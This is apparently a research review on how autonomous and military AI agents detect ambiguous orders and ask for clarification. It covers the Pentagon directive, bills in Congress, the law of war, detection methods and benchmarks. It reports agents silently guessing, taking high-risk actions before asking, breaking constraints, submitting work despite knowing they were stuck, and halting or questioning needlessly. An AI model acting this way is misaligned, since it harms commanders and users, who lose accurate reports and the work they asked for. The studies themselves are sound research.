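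Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. The provision followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use. If a company trained its model to halt when an order was unclear, officials might wonder whether the halt was a useful safety feature or a restriction imposed by the supplier. The Pentagon could avoid that dispute by writing its own requirement for the model to halt.

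The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. Public reporting up to 2 December contains no sign of an updated directive, so the 2023 version is the latest known. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without announcing it. It released both earlier versions to the public, so withholding a new one for long would be a change of practice.

The Pentagon has meanwhile moved quickly to set up a new headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the headquarters' first permanent commander and aims for initial operations by 1 October 2027. None of the reported milestones concerns the directive, although the new command would presumably have to follow it.

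A week after the president's order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six numbered questions about the update:

- how it would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from the recommendations of AI decision-support systems
- whether the department had assessed if adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory
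- how it was balancing fast adoption against enemy manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm
- what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host US forces
- whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory
- which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm from these systems

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed the senator the week after the letter. Gallego's question about decision-support systems is closely related to the problem of unclear orders, though he did not ask what a weapon should do with one. A commander who receives a bad recommendation needs to know whether it was based on a guess about what the request meant.

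Horowitz told NOTUS that the coming update was not a great worry, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. That is a fair point about weapons that miss or malfunction, but it is less reassuring about misread orders, because a drone that accurately attacks the wrong vehicle may look reliable in testing. Horowitz also saw an opening for Congress to put human decisions about the use of force into law.

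### Proposals in Congress

Several senators introduced bills on military AI in June 2026. Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would write much of the directive into law. Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is stricter. Each contains its own version of the rule on stopping or getting input:

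| Text | What sets off the duty | What the weapon must do | Whose input it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 directive | It cannot finish in the intended time | Terminate, or seek input before continuing | Operator |
| 2023 directive | It cannot finish within the intended time, area or other constraints | Terminate, or obtain input before continuing | Operator |
| Coons-Reed bill | Its design does not keep it within such limits | Terminate, or obtain input before continuing | Operator |
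| HALO Act | It cannot finish within the intended time, area, set of targets or other constraints | Terminate until people have evaluated the problem | Operator and commander |

The Coons-Reed bill's wording may weaken the rule by accident. The directive requires designers to build a weapon to stay within its limits, and requires the weapon to stop or get input if it cannot. The bill puts "or" between these requirements. Read literally, it would not require a weapon designed to stay within its limits to be able to stop itself or ask for input when something went wrong. The bill separately requires a way for people to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, but they would first have to notice the behaviour.

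The bill's exemptions also differ from the directive's. The bill would exempt supervised defensive weapons from all its requirements, while the directive exempts them only from the senior review. The bill is stricter on cyber operations, because it exempts only capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal in nature". It would also extend reviews from weapons to other AI capabilities, but it may not cover targeting software, because it exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Unless the department changed the directive, it would continue to apply alongside the bill.

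The HALO Act would require a weapon to terminate an engagement rather than keep it open while waiting for an answer. The operator and commander would then assess what had gone wrong and recommend changes before anyone prepared to engage again. The bill would also require a designated commander to review any action "likely to result in unintended engagement" before the weapon used force. This provision comes closer than any other in these texts to a duty to ask about an ambiguous order. Two plausible readings of an order give some reason to expect a mistake, but the review would still depend on the weapon detecting the second one.

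The designated commander is the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. For the drone at the bridge, that officer could be far from the road and unaware of the convoy. The requirement would prevent a junior operator from approving a doubtful attack, but it could also leave the convoy unprotected while the decision was referred up the chain of command.

Schiff's bill would bring back the 2012 rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. A drone that lost its link could then engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This would severely restrict many autonomous weapons, because militaries want them partly for places where an enemy jams the link.

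The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which it reported on 15 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed bill. They would require ways for operators to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, along with records of how it selected targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that commanders would have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force.

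Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) also mentions a central repository of incidents, which may be the most useful provision for studying unclear orders. Liang describes it as covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the department recorded the order as well as the outcome, analysts could see how often an agent had misread its instructions. They would learn less about needless halts unless units reported those too, and units may not consider an unnecessary stop an incident.

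In its version, the House Armed Services Committee tells the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the detail to the department than the Senate does. In the summer of 2026, Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

### Doubt in the law of war

The law of war has older rules about doubt, but they cover doubt about the target rather than about the order. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one (Article 50). Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the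 target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its armed forces rely on the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which for some years denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status. The department revised that passage in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

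Doubt about an order and doubt about a target can occur separately. "Destroy the east bridge" is a clear order, but the bridge may not be a lawful target if only civilians use it. "Stop traffic" is unclear even if closing the bridge and disabling it would both be lawful. If the agent asks which one the commander meant and is told "disable it", the answer clarifies the order but gives the agent no information about who uses the bridge.

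An operator's answer therefore settles less under the law of war than under the directive. The directive lets a weapon continue once it has obtained operator input. Under Article 57, that input does not justify continuing if the target has turned out to be a hospital. The operator must also give a good reason to think the target is military, such as a recent observation. The directive is consistent with this because it separately requires operators to obey the law of war, but an agent that treats every "continue" as settling every doubt would make it harder for them to do so.

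The US manual also explains that these legal duties fall on people, not weapons. This makes it important for an agent to report its doubts. If a drone's software estimates a 40% chance that a vehicle is an ambulance but doesn't report this, the people responsible for the attack may not know they have a reason to suspend it.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years at the United Nations in Geneva, where a group of experts has been drafting a text. Its 2025 drafts, which do not bind any state, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and included limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, similar to those in the 2023 directive.

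Countries still disagree about the basic standard. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. Britain's defence ministry uses "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Scharre describes as a centrepiece of its position at the talks. A designer could satisfy any of these phrases with a weapon that often asks for guidance or one that almost never does, depending on what a government considers appropriate.

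## How can a language model tell that an order is ambiguous?

Engineers have four main ways to find out whether an order is ambiguous. They can have the model rate its confidence, compare several interpretations it generates, use past cases to rule interpretations out, or add a separate check for missing information. None is reliable yet, and the first three can miss an interpretation that the model never generates.

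### Doubt about the order and doubt about the facts

The agent at the east bridge may not know what "clear" means, where the last truck is, or both. The commander can settle the first question by explaining the order. Answering the second requires a drone camera or a report from the convoy. The commander may have seen such a report, but the agent would then be relying on the report, not on the commander's authority over the order.

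Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the request, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two need different responses. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask or hold back, while missing knowledge is a reason to consult a tool, hedge the answer or improve the model. An agent that confuses them may ask the commander where a convoy is when it could check its camera footage, or search the footage to work out what the commander meant, which only the commander can say.

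### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to show the model the order and ask whether it is ambiguous, which takes one extra reply and works with any model. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this on ten models with 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which annotators had labelled ambiguous. Most models identified the ambiguous questions fairly well, often 60–80% of them, but did noticeably worse on the clear ones because they called too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, identifying around 90% of the clear questions but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

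The first bias would make an agent halt needlessly, and the second would make it guess without saying so. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how often a force's agents stop, even if their instructions stayed the same.

When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages, the models became better at recognising clear questions but no better at recognising ambiguous ones, and some became worse. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer. An agent at the bridge would have maps, camera feeds and unit reports. These would not explain what "stop" means, but they could make the agent more confident in a similar way.

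Better prompting has not helped much either. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a test of about 12,000 items, found that step-by-step reasoning and worked examples brought only marginal gains and could make models overconfident. Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the percentages are probably out of date. A force would still have to measure the bias of each new model, and check separately whether a model that recognises ambiguity goes on to ask.

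### Comparing several readings

Engineers can also ask the model ten times what the order means and see whether the replies agree. The replies involve some randomness, so a model with no strong favourite will give different ones. A program then groups replies that mean the same thing, so that "shut the road" and "put up barriers" count as one reading, and calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the replies are spread:

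H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of replies that support each reading. Suppose that eight replies to the bridge order say "close the road" and two say "disable the bridge". The entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. Other splits give these values:

| "Close the road" | "Disable the bridge" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 |

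If all ten replies are "close the road", the entropy is 0 even if the commander wanted the bridge disabled. Entropy also doesn't measure consequences. It would still be 0.72 if eight replies were "disable the bridge", although the agent would then be about to do something much harder to undo. Designers have to consider the stakes separately when they set the threshold for asking.

Entropy has the advantage of accounting for how common each reading is. Many ambiguous sentences have one reading that almost any listener would choose. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example "She's from Boston", which rarely refers to Boston, Georgia. An agent that asked about every possible second meaning would exhaust the people commanding it.

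Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write a clarifying question and then generate ten possible user answers. A second program groups the answers, and the entropy across the groups is the ambiguity score. In one example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The user meant awards won in 80% of the simulated answers and nominations in 20%, the same split as in the bridge example.

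Relying on the dominant reading works when the speaker intends it but fails when they mean something else. GPT-3 answered 52% of Zhang and Choi's trivia questions correctly without clarification when the intended readings followed the answers that annotators had originally given, but 23% when every valid reading counted equally. The dominant reading may also differ between civilians and soldiers. A model trained mostly on civilian text may associate "stop traffic" with police and barriers, while an engineer officer may think first of denying the bridge to the enemy. Therefore, if eight of a model's ten replies interpret the order as closing the road, that does not imply an 80% chance that this commander wants it closed.

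When a model votes repeatedly on whether an order is clear, the votes often all agree, which limits what a system can learn from them. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) had three small current models each vote ten times on whether an instruction to a robot was clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, both with and without a short reasoning step. All ten votes agreed on 74–98% of the instructions used for calibration, depending on the set-up. In two of the six set-ups, a system that relied only on these votes asked about every instruction that the model had unanimously voted clear, so it never carried out a clear instruction.

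A model's answers may also all agree because it lacks the knowledge to see a second reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only one film will give the same answer every time. Most of the earlier detectors that Tang and colleagues tested did little better than chance at detecting whether a model could itself produce more than one valid answer.

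One method makes the model check its alternatives. The model lists possible answers, writes a clarified question to fit each one, and then answers each question afresh. It keeps only the answers that it reliably gives again. This removes many invented alternatives, but it cannot add a reading that the model left off the list, and it cannot distinguish a mistake the model keeps repeating from a correct answer.

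Tang and colleagues' rule is that when only one answer remains, the model should give it, since it has no alternative to ask about. That is reasonable for trivia, but at the bridge the agent would guess without saying so and would have no sign that it was guessing.

Engineers can try to provoke disagreement between the model's plans. *PARAssist* (2026) describes earlier robot research in which researchers shuffled the list of objects in a scene and treated the request as ambiguous if the robot's planned actions changed. For the bridge order, engineers could shuffle the list of available units and see whether the plan switches from barriers to charges. A stable plan would be mildly reassuring, but the model could still be making the same mistake each time.

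A model's answers can disagree because it lacks knowledge or because the order is ambiguous. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) offered a way to separate these causes. The model writes several clarified versions of a request and answers each one several times. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the doubt comes from the request. If answers to the same version still vary, the model probably lacks knowledge. The ambiguity score is the entropy of all the answers minus the average entropy within each version.

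Nahum and colleagues argue that the answers can distort this score. Two readings may lead to the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. For example, if the agent would first send the engineers to the bridge under either reading, comparing first steps would show no disagreement. A model may also respond differently to two wordings of the same reading, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. They therefore compare the readings directly.

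Comparing possible readings of a request scored 63.3 on average across three sets of questions and database requests, against 60.9 for the best method that used answers. A score of 63 means that, given one ambiguous request and one clear one, the method picks out the ambiguous one about 63% of the time; guessing would score 50. The gain in accuracy is small, but the method also produced 4 to 26 times less text, which would matter to an agent with seconds to decide. Asking the model whether a request was ambiguous generally did worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 52 on questions about images, against 63 for comparing readings.

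### Using past cases to rule readings out

Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to decide how unlikely a reading must be before an agent can ignore it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, brought it to robots that plan with language models. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
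2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. In advance, people label the right option in a set of calibration cases. For each case, the program subtracts the probability of the right option from 1. A high score means that the model considered the right option unlikely.
4. The program sorts these scores and picks a cut-off that covers the desired share of cases.
5. In a new case, it keeps every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

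With 400 calibration cases and a 15% error allowance, the basic rule multiplies 401 by 0.85, which gives 340.85, and rounds up, so the cut-off is the 341st smallest score. It uses 401 because the new case is ranked with the 400 old ones. If the new case is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places, so it has a 341 in 401 chance, just over 85%, of falling at or below the cut-off. Ren and colleagues used a more cautious cut-off to be 99% confident of reaching the target with their particular calibration set.

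Suppose the 341st score is 0.75. The agent then keeps every reading with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives "close the road" a probability of 0.65 and "disable the bridge" 0.30, the agent keeps both and asks which is meant. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.18, the agent keeps only "close the road" and goes ahead.

The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, because a poor model produces a looser cut-off and more questions. Those questions can become a burden. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target of 75% success. The robot completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of the trials.

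The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases. A force might calibrate an agent on orders from exercises, where the right reading's score was above the cut-off about 15% of the time. In a real campaign, with an unfamiliar ally's vocabulary, damaged roads and an enemy trying to surprise the force, that share might rise to 40%. The new order's score would no longer be equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores, so the 85% guarantee would no longer hold. The agent would often discard the right reading, see only one left and act without asking, and the calculation would not show that conditions had changed.

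The main obstacle is finding 400 cases that resemble a future battle. Labelling is a smaller one, since 400 single-step cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half. Even with suitable cases, the guarantee is an average over all orders. An agent that handled routine movement orders almost perfectly could meet the 85% target even if it got most demolition orders wrong.

Derner agrees that the guarantee does not hold when the domain changes, but his results are more encouraging about the method in practice. When he calibrated a conformal rule on household instructions and applied it unchanged to a factory robot and a delivery robot, its errors were about as serious in total as those of his own system, which did best overall in those settings. The rule can therefore still work without the guarantee, although a commander could not know beforehand whether it would.

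KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes everything relevant in the scene, and that the person asked for help chooses the right option. Captain Nolan's gesture at Balaclava would have violated the second assumption.

### Checking for missing information

The fourth method uses a separate component to look for gaps before the agent starts work. In *CIRRA* (2026), a system for household robots, a language model compares every action in an instruction with the robot's lists of skills and known locations. If an action does not match exactly one skill, or a location is incomplete, the component writes a question with a short list of possible meanings.

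If the agent's skills included both placing barriers and laying charges, this could catch the ambiguity in "stop traffic", which a check for blank entries would miss. But *CIRRA*'s check covers only actions and locations, so it would probably overlook the undefined "clear". Such components mostly detect the kinds of gap their designers thought to list.

The skill list can also hide an ambiguity. If engineers had given the agent a single skill called "block route", covering both barriers and charges, "stop" would match only one skill and the agent would not ask. Designers could avoid this by listing actions with very different consequences as separate skills.

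*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) introduces a test of ambiguous commands in three-dimensional scenes and a two-stage detector called AmbiVer. The detector cannot account for objects that the vision system has missed. If a drone has not yet spotted a second bridge further east, "the east bridge" will seem clear. The extra stage also adds delay, which could make the detector unsuitable for robots that must respond in real time.

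### How the methods did with household robots

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks and compares several methods for detecting ambiguity on 800 examples from the set. The two tasks in each pair share a kitchen and nearly the same wording, but only one is ambiguous. For example, in a kitchen with both ceramic and glass mugs, one task asks the robot to pour coffee into a ceramic mug and the other asks it to pour coffee into "a mug".

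The missing detail depends on the user's preferences in 42% of the pairs, common sense in 42.5% and safety in 15.5%. A robot should always ask about preferences, but it should usually work out common-sense details for itself, such as that bread goes in the toaster. Similarly, an agent at the bridge should ask whether to destroy it, but not whether drivers need to be able to see the barrier.

Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo, two other conformal methods, a prompt that had the model label its own choice "Certain" or "Uncertain", and a baseline that never asked. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models. The simulated robot typically asked about everything or nothing. The overlap between the options the conformal methods kept and the real alternatives never reached 20%. In most cases, the one-line "Certain" or "Uncertain" prompt captured the intended action more often than the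 conformal methods did.

The likely reason is that the models, especially the GPT ones, scored their first choice much higher than the others, so usually only one option remained. Conformal prediction can move the cut-off, but that helps little when the scores look the same for clear and ambiguous orders. Easier tasks may also have contributed to KnowNo's earlier success. When Ivanova and colleagues reran it on 300 of its original tasks with GPT-3.5, it succeeded 79% of the time and asked for help in 80% of cases.

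Derner's study updates part of this test. He took 171 pairs from *AmbiK*, added clear, infeasible and unsafe instructions from other sources, and tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 in November 2026. His system combines the ten votes with a separate reply in which the model rates the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. The ratings can reveal doubt even when the votes are unanimous. He scored each decision by its potential harm: 1 point for a needless question, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one.

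The ratings helped most where the votes were least informative. Gemma 4 without reasoning, for example, voted unanimously on 98% of the calibration instructions. Adding the ratings cut its average penalty in the factory and delivery settings from 0.254 points per instruction to 0.028. On household instructions, the combined system's average penalty across all the models was 0.28 points, compared with 0.83 for a prompt that only told the model to execute, ask or refuse.

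The improvement came with more needless halts. The combined system carried out 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt. It also needed eleven model replies per decision instead of one. Derner tested only small, inexpensive models, so the strongest current models might need less help.

People do not fully agree on what counts as ambiguous. Derner judged 80 *AmbiK* instructions without seeing their labels and disagreed with ten of the labels. Officers would probably disagree about some military orders, and a force would have to settle those disagreements before it could measure how often its detector was wrong.

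The ability to notice that "a mug" could mean either of two mugs should carry over fairly well to military orders. How well a model would use context is harder to predict from these results. *AmbiK* presents each instruction without earlier conversation, so "Put the cup on the kitchen table" would count as ambiguous even if the user had just asked for the ceramic cup. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but commanders rarely give orders in isolation. Lord Raglan expected Lucan to read his message together with an earlier one, and an agent at the bridge might have hours of previous orders to draw on. Those orders could resolve the ambiguity or make the wrong reading look certain.

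## Do AI agents ask when they should, and does asking help?

Asking usually helps an agent complete an unclear task, but most agents ask too rarely unless they are instructed or trained to ask. In most of the tests, a program simulates the person who answers the agent's questions.

### Two measures of asking

Researchers need recall to detect guesses made without asking, and precision to detect needless halts. Recall is the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asks, and precision is the share of its questions that it needed to ask. Suppose an agent receives 100 orders, ten of which are ambiguous. If it asks about eight of those ten and about twelve clear orders, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%.

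An agent can do well on one measure by giving up on the other. If it questions every order, its recall is perfect, but its commander will soon stop listening. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, the test with 1,131 planted gaps described earlier, therefore combine the two measures in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 combines recall and precision into one score that stays close to the lower of the two. In one example, an agent finds four of the five gaps in a task but asks 50 questions to do so. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. An ordinary average would give 44%.

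Elfeki and colleagues count each gap separately, so an agent at the east bridge that asked about "stop" but not about "clear" would have a recall of 50%. Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a commander who fears a demolished bridge far more than an unnecessary radio call.

### How often agents ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice that a task lacks detail. It used 500 real software issues, such as bug reports, that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. A language model summarized each one, keeping the technical terms but dropping most of the detail. The agents received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask a question.

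The researchers also varied the instructions. The mildest version told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest told them that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Summaries it failed to question, mild wording | Full issues it questioned, mild wording | Summaries it failed to question, strong wording | Full issues it questioned, strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
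| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The stronger wording improved Claude Sonnet 4 on both counts. It made Llama question almost everything but made Deepseek-v2 ask much less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all, although it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at ordinary coding tasks. These models are now old, but their varied responses suggest that it is risky to rely on a line such as "ask if in doubt" in an agent's standing instructions.

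Precision, the share of questioned tasks that are actually unclear, is not in the table and depends on how common unclear tasks are. About half the tasks in this experiment were unclear. With the strong wording, Claude Sonnet 4 would question 82% of the unclear tasks (summaries) and 3% of the clear ones (full issues), for a precision of about 96%. If only 50 of a unit's 1,000 orders were unclear, the agent would, at the same error rates, question 41 of those and about 28 of the 950 clear orders, and its precision would fall to 59%. An agent that seemed to ask at the right times in testing could therefore annoy a commander who gives mostly clear orders.

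Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions that agents asked in their first three turns. This would miss agents that discovered a gap later, as they often must in the test by Elfeki and colleagues, where they can ask at any point. A task in that test counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
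|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Programming | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
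| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

No model asked about even half the gaps in the programming tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much standard engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution, even when it is wrong for the task. A military agent trained on doctrine might likewise assume that a commander wants whatever the manual recommends.

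Success fell so far partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and each task had nearly four on average. If an agent has a 62% chance of catching each of four gaps independently, it has only about a 15% chance of catching all four in one attempt. An order with several ambiguities is therefore much harder to handle than one would expect from tests with a single gap.

The test also makes guessing look worse than it often is, because Elfeki and colleagues deliberately kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking. An agent choosing between closing the bridge and disabling it has a fair chance of guessing right. The fall from 91% to 38% is therefore a poor estimate of how much worse agents would do if they silently guessed at the meaning of ordinary orders. The recall figures are more useful because they measure how often an agent noticed a gap and asked about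 it.

### From noticing a gap to asking about it

An agent can know that it lacks information and still not ask. Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The GPT models typically formed a wrong belief and acted on it without noticing a problem. In 45% of one category of its failures, however, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Better detection of missing information would help the GPT models, but Claude also needed something to make it ask when it had doubts.

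Search agents can get stuck in a similar way. When a query is vague or contains a mistake, an agent may keep searching for something only the user can tell it, and it often does worse than an agent that guesses straight away. At the bridge, an agent with this problem might review hours of drone footage to find out what the commander meant by "stop".

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, had one agent check the record of the work for missing information while a second explored the code and wrote the fix. On a version of the same software issues with details removed, the pair solved 69.4% using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

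*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article that summarises the revised study, reports that an agent that could not ask solved 54.8% of the issues, and one given the issues in full solved 70.4%. The single agent therefore recovered about 41% of the success lost to missing detail, and the pair recovered about 94%.

The pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks, averaging three each time. On the remaining tasks it solved 77%, almost the same as the agent that could not ask. This suggests that it mostly refrained from asking when it didn't need help, although the full details might still have helped on some of those tasks. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the same arrangement also solved 69.4% but averaged nearly nine questions. Two agents can therefore perform equally well while placing very different demands on a commander.

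The pair also asked earlier, with about 85% of its questions coming in the early and middle stages of a task. The single agent left 44% of its questions until the late stages, when it had already committed to an approach. Engineers can undo a late change to software fairly easily, but if an agent asks what "stop" means after it has sent a team to cut the bridge deck, the answer may come too late.

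*CONTRA* (2026) uses another way to separate the steps for coding agents, because models that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. It first searches broadly for questions whose answers would change the program, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it had the best combined score for recall and precision among the methods compared, on agents built with GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models.

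### What makes a question useful

Good questions depend on what the agent has already found out for itself. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions that the code could not answer. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some that it could have answered by reading the code, but by the study's measure it obtained only slightly more information than Claude Sonnet 4.

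Llama asked fewer questions, but they were often too general, such as whether any workarounds existed. Deepseek-v2 instead asked about technical details that the person reporting a bug would be unlikely to know. A military agent could make the same mistake by asking a commander how much explosive to use on a bridge, which engineers can work out. It would do better to ask whether the bridge needs to be usable tomorrow, since only the commander can say.

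Some agents that ask a weak first question make up for it later in the conversation. *ClarEval* measured the share of missing technical details that coding agents raised in their first reply and the share they had cleared up by the end of a conversation. GPT-5-Coder led on both, with 66% in the first reply and 95% by the end. It needed an average of 1.5 turns to clear up a detail, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Across the eleven agents, performance in the first reply correlated only weakly (0.32) with performance over a conversation. A force that expects commanders to have time for only one reply should therefore test agents under that limit.

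### When the answers help

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran another experiment in which every agent had to question a simulated user, so that they could measure the value of answers separately from the decision to ask. Asking improved the success rates of all six models, by as much as 74% in relative terms over working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it achieved with full issues, compared with 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama.

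The answers did not save effort. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps when it could ask, compared with 65 when it could not. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, received the answer and then searched for the file anyway. It solved 52% of the issues on which it obtained file locations and 55% of the others. An agent that ignores an answer about an order could be more dangerous than one that never asks, because the commander would think the ambiguity had been resolved.

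Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, found that the benefit depends on what is wrong with the instruction. They introduced four kinds of fault into tasks and compared agents that could ask with agents that could not. In operating-system and database tasks, asking raised the average success of seven models by these amounts:

| Fault in the instruction | Similar fault in the bridge order | Average gain from asking |
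|---|---|---|
| A missing or wrong detail | No time for reopening the road | 20 points |
| Ambiguous wording | "Stop" as closing or disabling | 15 points |
| An unclear goal | No reason for stopping the traffic | 9 points |
| A false assumption | The convoy has already left | 8 points |

An agent can easily ask for a missing detail, and a short answer supplies it, but asking about a false assumption is harder because the agent first has to find it by checking the facts.

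Asking made the agents less successful when they worked through online services that accept only commands in a fixed format, by an average of 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. After switching to conversation, some agents stopped writing their commands in the required format. Others gave up when they received an ordinary error message. An orchestrator might control drones through similarly rigid messages, so a force would need to check that the orchestrator can still issue a valid command after a conversation with its operator.

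Agents also tended to act before asking. Bao and colleagues studied operating-system and database tasks where agents could take high-risk actions. When the instruction had a missing detail or a false assumption, agents took such an action without first asking a useful question in about 70% of cases. Questions they asked later could still improve their score for asking, but could not prevent the damage.

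### Missing rules

An agent is more likely to stop for a missing goal than for a missing rule, because it can often finish the job without knowing the rule. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The study ran five newer models, from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families, in four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs including repeats.

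When goals were unclear, the share of tasks agents completed fell by 57 percentage points. When constraints were unclear, agents mostly finished the task but broke at least one constraint. Completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs in which agents obeyed all the constraints fell by 73 points.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, asking could help agents finish much of the work they had left undone, but it would not prevent most of the rule violations. Those violations would likely remain because agents seldom asked when a constraint was unclear, since they could continue without an answer.

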